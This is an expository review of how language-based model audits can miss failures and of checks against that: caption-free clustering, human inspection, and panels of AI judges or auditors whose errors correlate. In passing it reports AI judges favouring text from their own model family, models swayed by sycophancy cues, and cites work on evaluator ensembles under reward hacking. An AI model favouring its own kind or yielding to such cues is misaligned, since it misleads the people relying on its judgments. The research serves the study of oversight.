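# Diverse auditors, caption-free clustering and human inspection as checks on language-based model audits

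## How language-based audits find failures, and where they can miss them

An audit of a machine-learning model is a search for the kinds of input on which the model fails. Overall accuracy does not reveal them, because a model that is right 92 per cent of the time may spread its mistakes evenly or concentrate them on one type of photograph or one group of patients. People used to look for such patterns by reading through the errors. Increasingly, language models and image captioners (programs that write a sentence about a picture) look for them, and people read the result. This is fast and the output is easy to understand, but a failure goes unreported if the software does not detect it or does not put it into words.

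The *target model* is the model being audited, and the *auditor* is the model, tool or person that looks for its failures. A *slice* is a set of inputs that share some property, such as photographs taken at night. An *error slice* is one on which the target model does much worse than average, and *slice discovery* means finding error slices without knowing in advance which properties matter. An audit is *language-first* if the auditor describes failures in words before grouping or testing them.

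Error slices often come from a *spurious feature*, or confounder, which is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis tend to appear together in the training images, and the classifier relies on the tube. It was right for about 98 per cent of pneumothorax patients with a tube and 31 per cent of those without one, a group that includes untreated patients.

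Some causes of failure are harder to name than a chest tube. In an invented example, a city has ten cameras along its cycle paths and a detector that decides whether a photograph contains a bicycle. One camera has an ageing sensor that gives every picture a faint green cast. The city tests the detector on 1,000 photographs of bicycles, 100 from each camera. The detector misses 30 of the 100 from that camera and 5 of the 100 from each of the others. The overall miss rate of 7.5 per cent looks unremarkable, but 30 of the 75 misses come from one camera. Nobody recorded which camera took which photograph, so the tint is the only evidence that those 30 share a source.

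### Two methods that start from words

Both of the methods below rely on embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an input inside a model, and similar inputs have similar embeddings. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and it was trained to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. This shared space is called a *joint image-text embedding*, and it makes it possible to measure how well a phrase fits a picture by comparing their embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

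Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use this in a method called Bias-to-Text. A captioner writes a sentence for each image of a given class that the target model got wrong. A keyword extractor then pulls out up to 20 words or short phrases that recur in those sentences. Finally, CLIP scores each keyword $a$:

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

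Here $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set of images in the class that the target misclassified, $D_{\text{correct}}$ is the set it classified correctly, and sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in a set. A keyword that fits both sets equally well scores near zero and just describes the class. In a test on a classifier that confused waterbirds with landbirds when the background was land, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. A difference of two cosines cannot exceed 2, so the published scores must have been scaled up. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the method found the keyword "flower" for images of ants that the target had classified as bees.

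In the bicycle example, the captioner describes the 75 missed photographs in phrases such as "a man riding down a street" and "a bike against a wall at night". The extractor returns "street", "wall" and "night", and "night" may score well because some of the other 45 misses were dark. CLIP's score can reject a bad keyword, but CLIP only scores keywords taken from the captions. It never scores "green tint" because no caption contains the phrase.

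LADDER, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, gives a language model more to do:

1. Fit a linear map from the target model's internal representation of an image to CLIP's image embedding, or to a medical equivalent of CLIP. This brings what the target itself encodes into a space that also holds text.
2. For one class, average the mapped representations of the images that the target got right, and subtract the average for those it got wrong.
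3. From a body of captions or medical reports, retrieve the sentences whose embeddings best match that difference (200 sentences for everyday photographs, 100 for medical images).
4. Give the sentences, without any images, to a language model. It returns a list of *failure hypotheses*, statements in words of a group on which the target may do worse, with five test sentences for each.
5. Average the embeddings of the test sentences and compare every image with the result. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. If their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10 per cent, they form an error slice.

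Bias-to-Text looks for what the failing images contain, whereas LADDER looks for what the successful images contain and the failing ones lack. LADDER's approach suits the chest tube well, but its design suggests that it would handle the colour cast badly. The successful bicycle photographs share ordinary colour, which captions hardly ever mention. Ghosh and colleagues did not test such a case.

Both methods beat the earlier ones their developers compared them with, but on benchmarks where the bias was already known and had an everyday or clinical name. The colour cast is not known in advance and has no such name.

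### Four points at which the cast can disappear

A captioner may leave out the detail an audit needs. Captions are short, and people write them to communicate, not to list everything in the image. In one densely labelled collection, *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) counted about eight main objects per photograph, of which a caption mentioned 2.7 on average. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied language about space, time, number and negation. It found similar omissions in captions written by models, and larger models and more data did not cure the resulting weaknesses. It regards colour words as comparatively well covered, since "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of the captions in one web-scale collection. But people have much less reason to mention that a whole photograph is very slightly green than that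 a shoe is black.

Asking the captioner directly about tints might help, though not reliably. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) showed vision-language models photographs with distortions, including colour shifts, and asked them to choose the correct type and severity from four descriptions. Guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 38.4 per cent of the time at the mildest severity and 72.9 per cent at the strongest. Its score at the mildest severity was well below the average model's, but even the best model scored only 61.9 per cent overall.

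A captioner can also detect an unusual feature of an image but describe it wrongly. Kim and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on photographs with artificial frost added, and the top keywords were "room", "glass" and "window". They count this as a success because a frosted picture looks like a view through a window, and the classifier did perform worse on the "window" images (55.9 per cent accuracy, against 67.7 per cent overall). But someone who took the keyword literally would collect photographs taken through windows. The captioner might similarly describe the bicycle photographs as foggy or old. On chest X-rays, it produced nonsense such as "broken nose".

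An auditor can instead skip captions and compare images directly with a stock of sentences. This can still miss the colour cast, either because no sentence describes it or because the embedding does not separate it. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes failures by selecting from a sentence set that the user supplies, so it cannot report a colour cast that the set does not mention. The evaluation will not show the gap, because the list of correct answers comes from the same set. As for the embedding, *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) traces poor recognition of distortions to features that are lost when a model aligns images with language. Fine-tuning to improve that alignment raised accuracy from 14.92 to 84.43 per cent.

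The image embeddings may still contain the information. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that image embeddings carry traces of the camera and of later processing, including traces too subtle for people to see. For one version of CLIP, 70.0 per cent of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same broad type of camera (smartphone or not). So the images of tinted bicycles could be close together in CLIP's embedding space even if no sentence is near them.

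The remaining risk is the language model that writes the hypotheses. Given 200 sentences about bicycles and streets, it will probably propose darkness, rain, crowds or a bicycle half hidden behind a car, because these usually trouble detectors. Ghosh and colleagues did test LADDER on an unusual cue. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs, with the yellow box nearly always on the left for one of the two classes. LADDER's hypotheses included the relative position of the boxes, along with small birds and birds on branches. But the captions already described the boxes and their positions, so the test shows that a language model can pick out a strange cause from text that mentions it, but not whether it can find one the text doesn't mention. *GH-ESD* (2025), a later method, uses a language model's prior knowledge from the start, alongside descriptions of image regions.

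*CB-SLICE* (2026) argues more broadly that explanations from helper models of this kind may be inaccurate or biased, because the helpers have no connection to the internal logic of the model under study. LADDER's first step partly addresses this by starting from the target model's own representation, but the sentences and hypotheses still come from outside that model.

Ghosh and colleagues offer a way around all four points. They assume that whatever causes a bias leaves a trace in some text, such as logs or file headers, even if captions omit it. When they gave a language model the records attached to mammograms, which included an identifier for the machine, it proposed causes that no caption would contain. One was a difference in how the files encode brightness, which was associated with a 10 per cent gap in accuracy. The same procedure could find the city's faulty camera without anyone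 noticing the tint, but only if the city's files included a camera number.

### Why a missed failure stays missed

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into two stages, forming a hypothesis and then validating it on more data. In its running example, a developer sees a toxicity classifier flag a few harmless comments that mention Muslims, suspects a general problem, and gathers many more comments on the subject to check.

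Validation can rule out false hypotheses, but it can't reveal a failure that no hypothesis describes. If one hypothesis is that fog causes errors, the city can collect 200 foggy photographs, see that the detector handles them, and drop the idea with only some work wasted. No hypothesis covers the colour cast, so nobody collects tinted photographs to test it. By then the audit may well have confirmed that the detector struggles at night, and this finding makes the audit look successful. The errors that darkness does not explain are only a weak hint of another problem, since almost every model makes some errors that nobody can explain.

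### Three checks and how to judge them

One proposed check is to use auditors from different *model families*, meaning models from different developers or built on different base models. This affects the captions and the hypotheses, where the audit's words originate. It helps to the extent that the auditors have different *blind spots*, meaning kinds of failure that an auditor systematically doesn't report, no matter how many examples it receives. When Kim and colleagues tried five captioners, all five led to the major keywords, such as "man" and "forest", but they differed on finer ones like "rainforest". This is mildly encouraging, but people commonly write about all of these things. If every captioner learned from text that leaves out faint tints, adding a second one helps little.

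*Caption-free clustering* groups the errors before using any text. A program sorts them by their embeddings or by attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the target's answer. The tinted photographs can then form a group even if a captioner ignores the color cast, although the embedding may sort them by street or weather instead.

People then have to inspect the unlabelled groups and describe what they see. A green tint should be easier to recognise in thirty photographs side by side than in one. But human inspection is not a gold standard here. In the test by Goyal and colleagues, three people with experience in imaging averaged 60.2 per cent each on single photographs, and 65.7 per cent by majority vote, only a little above the best model.

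For each of these checks, we need to know which failures that matter to a language-first audit it caught or missed, how much computation and human time it used, and how many false leads it produced.

Measuring what an audit missed requires knowing the answer beforehand, so researchers plant a failure or use data in which someone has already marked the slices. A common measure is *precision at 10*, which Ghosh and colleagues take from *Domino* (2022), an earlier slice-discovery method. A method returns several groups, each ranked by how strongly its members belong. For a true slice $s_i$ and a discovered slice $\hat{s}_j$, let $P_{10}(s_i, \hat{s}_j)$ be the share of the ten highest-ranked members of $\hat{s}_j$ that belong to $s_i$. Each of the $l$ true slices gets the score of its best match, and the method gets the average:

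$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_j P_{10}(s_i, \hat{s}_j)$$

If the best group for the colour cast has eight tinted photographs among its top ten, the score is 0.8. But ten photographs picked at random from the city's 75 misses would include four tinted ones on average, a score of 0.4, and taking the best of several groups raises the chance score further. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone could tell what the ten pictures have in common. *Domino* reports that slice discovery is particularly difficult when the slice is weak.

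The language-first methods are fast and inexpensive, which sets a high bar for alternatives. Kim and colleagues captioned 19,867 images in about half an hour on a single graphics card, then extracted and scored the keywords in less than a minute. Ghosh and colleagues spent $2.51 to have GPT-4o write the hypotheses for all six of their datasets.

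## Nine language-model judges with the information of two

The most direct measurements of whether models from different families miss different things come from a related task, judging, in which several language models label the same items and the majority label becomes the panel's answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

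The task was natural language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two explanations of a situation. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for each item, and the label most of them chose counts as correct. Individual judges got 28 to 36 per cent of the MNLI items wrong by that standard, so there were many errors to compare.

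### How nine votes shrink to two

Each judge's errors form a list with a 1 for each item it gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. Two judges' lists have a correlation of 1 if both err on exactly the same items, and a correlation near 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs of judges.

To convert this into votes, consider how much the average error of the panel varies from item to item. Suppose there are $k$ judges, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between judges is $\bar{\phi}$. The variance of the average then contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

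$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\bar{\phi}\,\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of votes*, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

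Kohli takes the formula from survey statistics. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula for judges that give numerical scores. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar{\phi}$, here 2.56, so no number of judges with this correlation would supply more than 2.56 votes. Five of the nine judges supply 1.96 votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

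Kohli also tried to make the judges differ by rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers, but the effective number of independent judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Judges from different model families shared errors almost as often as judges from the same family.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three datasets and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They point out that this number depends on treating every answer as either right or wrong. The 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people at matching the mix of labels given by the 100 people. On a measure of how varied the judges' errors were, the panel matched 4.2 to 6.5 people. "Two votes" therefore accurately describes the panel's worth for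 agreement with a single correct label, but somewhat understates it for other purposes.

Several of Kohli's judges are old, especially GPT-4o, but newer models have not been more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three count as only 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges will all appear to miss an item whose label is wrong.

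### What the panel got wrong together

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Multiplying their nine error rates gives an expected 0.04 such items, and no model of independent voting that Kohli considered predicts even one. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the label that counts as correct, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong. For the other 29, at least half had chosen it, so the errors are harder to dispute. In about half of the 51, the judges labelled the item a contradiction when most people had not, which suggests a shared tendency rather than chance.

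All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1 per cent) were wrong. Kohli calculates that the error rate would have been about 0.02 per cent if the judges had been independent.

To measure how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel without correlated votes. The starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, approaching certainty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. Within each group he recorded how often each judge gave each label, then drew votes independently at those rates, 10,000 times per item. The table compares the simulated panel with the real one (accuracies in per cent).

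| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Independent votes (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Actual majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |

The simulation allows for items that are hard for everybody, but only as far as human disagreement reveals them. An item that people find easy and every model finds hard counts as a failure of independence. This is the right way to count for an audit, because the whole panel shares a blind spot on such an item.

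The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other two datasets. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge using the correct answers, which someone running a real panel would not have. In contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, ran 21 judge configurations whose effective number of votes was about 2.6, and the panel outperformed each of them. A low effective number of votes therefore limits the gain from voting but does not rule it out.

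More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement without using correct answers, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent but lowered it on MNLI from 72.0 to 70.7. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised MNLI to 72.2. The best stable result closed 11 per cent of the shortfall. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21 per cent of it on a fourth dataset but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI. Part of the reason is that no weighting can produce the right answer when all nine judges are wrong.

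Choosing the judges more carefully helps slightly more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate but less redundant ones. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although they measured the gain on the same items they had used to choose the replacements.

### Whether people are more independent

Kohli reports roughly twice as many effective votes for people as for the models: 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human labels, as if from ten interchangeable annotators. The figures therefore describe strangers picked from a large crowd, and people with a shared background, such as three radiologists who trained at the same hospital, might share far more of their errors.

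A more serious problem with the comparison is that the correct label is whatever most of the 100 people chose. If most of them made the same mistake, it became the correct label and wasn't counted as a human error. Kohli's method can therefore detect a blind spot that the models share, but not one that people share.

People do share them, and engineers learned this well before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every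 version on one million random test cases and compared the outputs with a trusted reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of the two cases. Keeping the students apart could not prevent this, because the difficulty was in the geometry.

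*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with programs written by AI agents based on 23 models, and reports that groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs. Knight and Leveson had warned against taking their result as proof that the method never works. They concluded that it may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently.

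### Voting and pooling

All of this concerns votes, in which a right answer counts only if enough of the panel gives it. A search for failures can instead pool the auditors' findings, keeping whatever any one of them reports. Suppose three auditors examine the city's bicycle detector, and only one reports that it fails on photographs with a green tint. Pooling would keep that report, which a majority vote would discard.

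Correlated misses hurt pooling too, but less. Take two auditors that each miss a share $q$ of the failures, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given failure is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The term $q^2$ is the share of failures both auditors would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest is the covariance. If each auditor misses 40 per cent of the failures, then $q^2$ is 0.16 and $q(1-q)$ is 0.24. At a correlation of 0.4, close to the average in Kohli's panel, both miss 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.256 of the failures. The table also includes results for an audit that reports only failures found by both auditors.

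| Correlation of misses | Both miss | At least one finds it | Both find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 25.6% | 74.4% | 45.6% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% |

At a correlation of 0.4, adding the second auditor raises coverage from 60 to 74.4 per cent, which is three fifths of the gain from an independent auditor and probably well worth having. But if both auditors must agree, coverage falls from 60 to 45.6 per cent.

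A majority vote can discard many correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of them, the best single model on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model on 98.4 per cent. The vote did so poorly because, when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

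At least one model had the right answer on 300 questions, and the vote produced it on 257. Pooling could recover at most the 43 right answers that the vote lost, but nothing in the pooled answers shows which ones are right. On 205 questions, some models were right and others wrong. A lawyer trying to recover the 43 would have to check all 205 and know enough Colombian law to overrule a confident majority.

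Even the 98.4 per cent overstates what the pool can do. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so at least one of 15 independent guessers would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the effect of the options directly with 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got essentially every question right in multiple-choice form, but when the options were removed, every model failed on 10 of the 79, or 12.7 per cent. An audit is much more like the version without options, because nobody gives the auditor a short list of possible failures that includes the real one.

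All 15 models answered five of the legal questions incorrectly. In two of them, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", which models tend to pass over for more concrete options. Another referred to a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed point of doctrine. So when every model gets a question wrong, they may share a weakness, but the question may also be faulty or lack necessary information.

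### What pooling costs in a search

A judge is given a particular item to assess, whereas an auditor in an open-ended search has to think of the problem first. Kohli notes that error correlations may differ for tasks such as code review. Auditors' errors could be more correlated than judges' if every auditor thinks of the same few possible problems, or less correlated if they look for different ones.

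Searching computer code for defects is closer to an open-ended audit, though still narrower. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models read short Python functions with their specifications and decide whether to block them. The set held 110 defective functions, which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 correct functions. One model reading each function eight times flagged 30.0 per cent of the defective functions and 16.0 per cent of the correct ones. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised these figures to 48.2 and 36.0 per cent. The larger pool caught 20 more defective functions but also produced 30 more false alarms for someone to examine.

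Models from the three families missed the other 57 defective functions in every reading. After 40 readings from six families, 32 were still undetected. According to two model raters, 25 of those 32 involved behaviour that the specification did not define, so neither careful reading nor more auditors could have revealed what the hidden tests expected.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of five models reviewing code changes, found that pooling two models' findings lowered F1, a score that balances coverage against false reports. The models mostly found the same bugs, so the second one mainly added its own false positives. None of the five found anything in 19 of the 150 samples. The result is not universal. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two different models caught 56.7 per cent of planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by one model.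 However, it did not separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the models' ability.

F1 may also be the wrong score for an audit because it gives equal weight to precision and coverage. A hospital checking an X-ray classifier might be willing to dismiss ten false leads to find one group of patients whom the classifier fails, but a team with only one afternoon might not. Pooling makes sense where false leads are easy to check, as they are in the bicycle example.

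### Why the average correlation cannot predict a shared miss

For two auditors, the miss rates and the correlation determine how many failures both will miss, but with three or more, the miss rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine how many failures all of them will miss. Here are two imaginary panels of three auditors, each panel facing 1,000 failures. In both, every auditor misses 400 failures and every pair has a correlation of 0.4.

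| Number of failures | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three miss | 256 | 112 |
| Exactly two miss | 0 | 432 |
| Exactly one misses | 432 | 0 |
| None misses | 312 | 456 |
| Found by pooling | 744 | 888 |
| Found by majority vote | 744 | 456 |

In panel A, whenever two auditors miss a failure, the third misses it too, so adding a third auditor to the pool finds nothing new. In panel B, one auditor often finds a failure that the other two miss. The panels have the same average correlation, so the formula gives both 1.67 effective votes. Yet pooling finds 144 more failures with panel B, while voting finds 288 more with panel A.

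Chen proves the general point: for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. He also describes a simple way in which this can happen. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the failures lies in a blind spot common to every auditor, and that each auditor misses any other failure independently with probability $a$. Then the chance that all $m$ auditors miss a failure is

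$$P(\text{all miss}) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,a^m$$

Adding auditors shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change $\pi$. Two auditors with 40 per cent miss rates and a correlation of 0.4 fit this pattern if $\pi$ is 0.21 and $a$ is 0.24. Their pooled coverage is 74.4 per cent, as before. A third auditor of the same kind would raise it to 77.9 per cent, but adding more could never raise it above 79 per cent.

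Real language models show signs of such a common core. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. The gap was absent for pairs and widened as the pool grew, as the formula implies. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction. The same pattern appeared on competitive programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 out of 63.

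Anyone who wants to know how often a panel misses a failure altogether therefore has to count such cases directly rather than rely on the auditors' reports. Afrin and Shihab prove that when all judges share an error, their scores are exactly what they would be if the error were the truth, so the error can't be detected from the scores or from the disagreement between judges. In the city's case, if no auditor mentions the tint, the reports look the same as they would if no camera were faulty. The count requires planted or hand-labelled failures, and the result may not apply to kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

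## Does an auditor from another model family help?

Kohli's nine judges labelled each item separately. An auditor can instead read another model's reasoning and decide whether to accept its answer. People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, and a model from a different family might likewise flag reasoning that the first model would accept. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Chain-of-Models*.

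### One model checks another's answers

The first model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It answered 200 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, most with many more than four options. Wang and colleagues added a misleading cue to each question, and tested four kinds of cue:

- **Bandwagon:** the prompt states that 87 per cent of respondents chose a particular option.
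- **Authority:** it states that leading professors chose that option.
- **Distraction:** a plausible but irrelevant paragraph comes before the question.
- **Sycophancy:** the user mentions personally thinking that the answer is a particular option.

The auditor received the same prompt, including the cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and then gave the final answer. Its instructions did not mention bias. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

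| | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, no auditor | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-7B, audited by Qwen-72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-72B, audited by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen-72B, audited by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-72B, audited by MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-72B, audited by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
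| Qwen-72B, audited by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

The best auditor depended on the bias. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 16 points on authority bias but did not improve it on sycophancy. GLM-5 raised it by 23.5 points on sycophancy but lowered it by 25.5 points on bandwagon bias. Only 7 of the 20 cross-family results were better than using no auditor, and each result came from 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

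The same-family row is not a fair comparison, because its first model is the much smaller Qwen-7B, so it shows a large model correcting a small one from the same family. It is unknown how well a Qwen auditor would check Qwen-72B, or how well Qwen-72B would check itself. Even so, the same-family pair averaged 80.7 per cent over the four biases, a higher average than four of the five cross-family pairs.

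Some of the audits made things much worse. On bandwagon questions Kimi was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered alone, and Qwen 83.0 per cent, yet with Kimi auditing Qwen the figure was 40.0. To see how this can happen, let $a$ be the first model's accuracy, $b$ the share of its right answers that the auditor spoils, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the auditor fixes. The final accuracy is

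$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

so the audit helps only if $(1-a)c > ab$. When the first model is right 83 per cent of the time, the auditor has to fix wrong answers at nearly five times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95.5 per cent the ratio is 21 to 1, which may be why no auditor improved the distraction results. For Kimi to end up at 40.0 per cent, it must have spoiled at least 52 per cent of Qwen's right answers.

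That is a strange result for a capable model, and the instructions may partly explain it. Under the published audit prompt, the auditor must choose the better of two responses and answer "A or B", which doesn't suit a question with options up to J. If Wang and colleagues used the same wording here, some of the auditors may have failed because of the format.

Adding more auditors didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues passed the bandwagon questions through six models in turn. Accuracy was 39.0 per cent with Qwen-72B first and Kimi last, and 83.5 per cent in the reverse order, almost the same as Qwen's accuracy alone.

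### Choosing the auditor for each bias

Since no auditor was best throughout, Wang and colleagues score each candidate separately for each bias:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,d + 0.3\,r + 0.5\,e$$

Here $d$ measures how differently the candidate and the first model respond to a few probe prompts, $r$ is the candidate's accuracy when it answers alone under that bias, and $e$ is the pair's accuracy on the half of the questions used for calibration. The other half were used for testing. GPT-4o had the highest score for three biases, and GLM-5 had the highest for sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring auditor for each bias gave 88.4 per cent accuracy on the test questions, compared with 82.4 per cent when GPT-4o was the auditor for every bias and 80.5 per cent with no auditor.

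The useful term in the formula is $e$, the direct measurement. Kimi behaved least like Qwen and also did well alone, so without $e$ the formula selects Kimi for all four biases and accuracy drops to 66.0 per cent. GPT-4o, the best auditor on three biases, behaved about as similarly to Qwen as models in the same family behave to each other. This counts against the explanation that an outside auditor helps because it has different blind spots.

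An audited question needs two model calls instead of one and takes about twice as long. Wang and colleagues put average resource use at 1.8 times the original, because questions without a cue skip the audit. Calibration with five candidates, four biases and 100 questions per bias takes another 2,000 audits of questions with known answers. The system must also identify which bias is present. In the experiment, a keyword search was enough because Wang and colleagues had written the cues themselves.

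Anyone free to change the first model could use Kimi alone. It averaged 88.6 per cent over the full set of questions, about the same as the selected pairs, and needed only one call per question. Wang and colleagues intend their method for organisations that have to keep their existing judge.

The need for calibration is a more basic obstacle for an audit than the cost. The city can measure which auditor best catches a known problem such as darkness, but it can't calibrate for the green tint before anyone knows the tint matters.

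### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also be lenient towards text from its own model family, which is another reason to use an auditor from a different one. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of answers to the same prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

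An obvious measure is how much more a judge supports its own family than the other families. But a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore hold the answers fixed and compare judges. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the preference of family $f$ is

$$\text{FPS}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

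The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average support of 0.620, and the other three judges gave the same answers 0.544, a preference of 7.6 percentage points. The obvious measure would have given 16.0 points, mostly because Qwen's answers were good. It would also have hidden almost all of Yi's preference, because Yi's answers were weak. With the corrected measure, all four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 6.7 points on average, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

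Much of this preference is associated with how familiar the text is to the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and this was typically about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for the others. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to a regression that already accounted for answer quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61 per cent. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference. A clear, well-organised answer might be both easier to predict and better.

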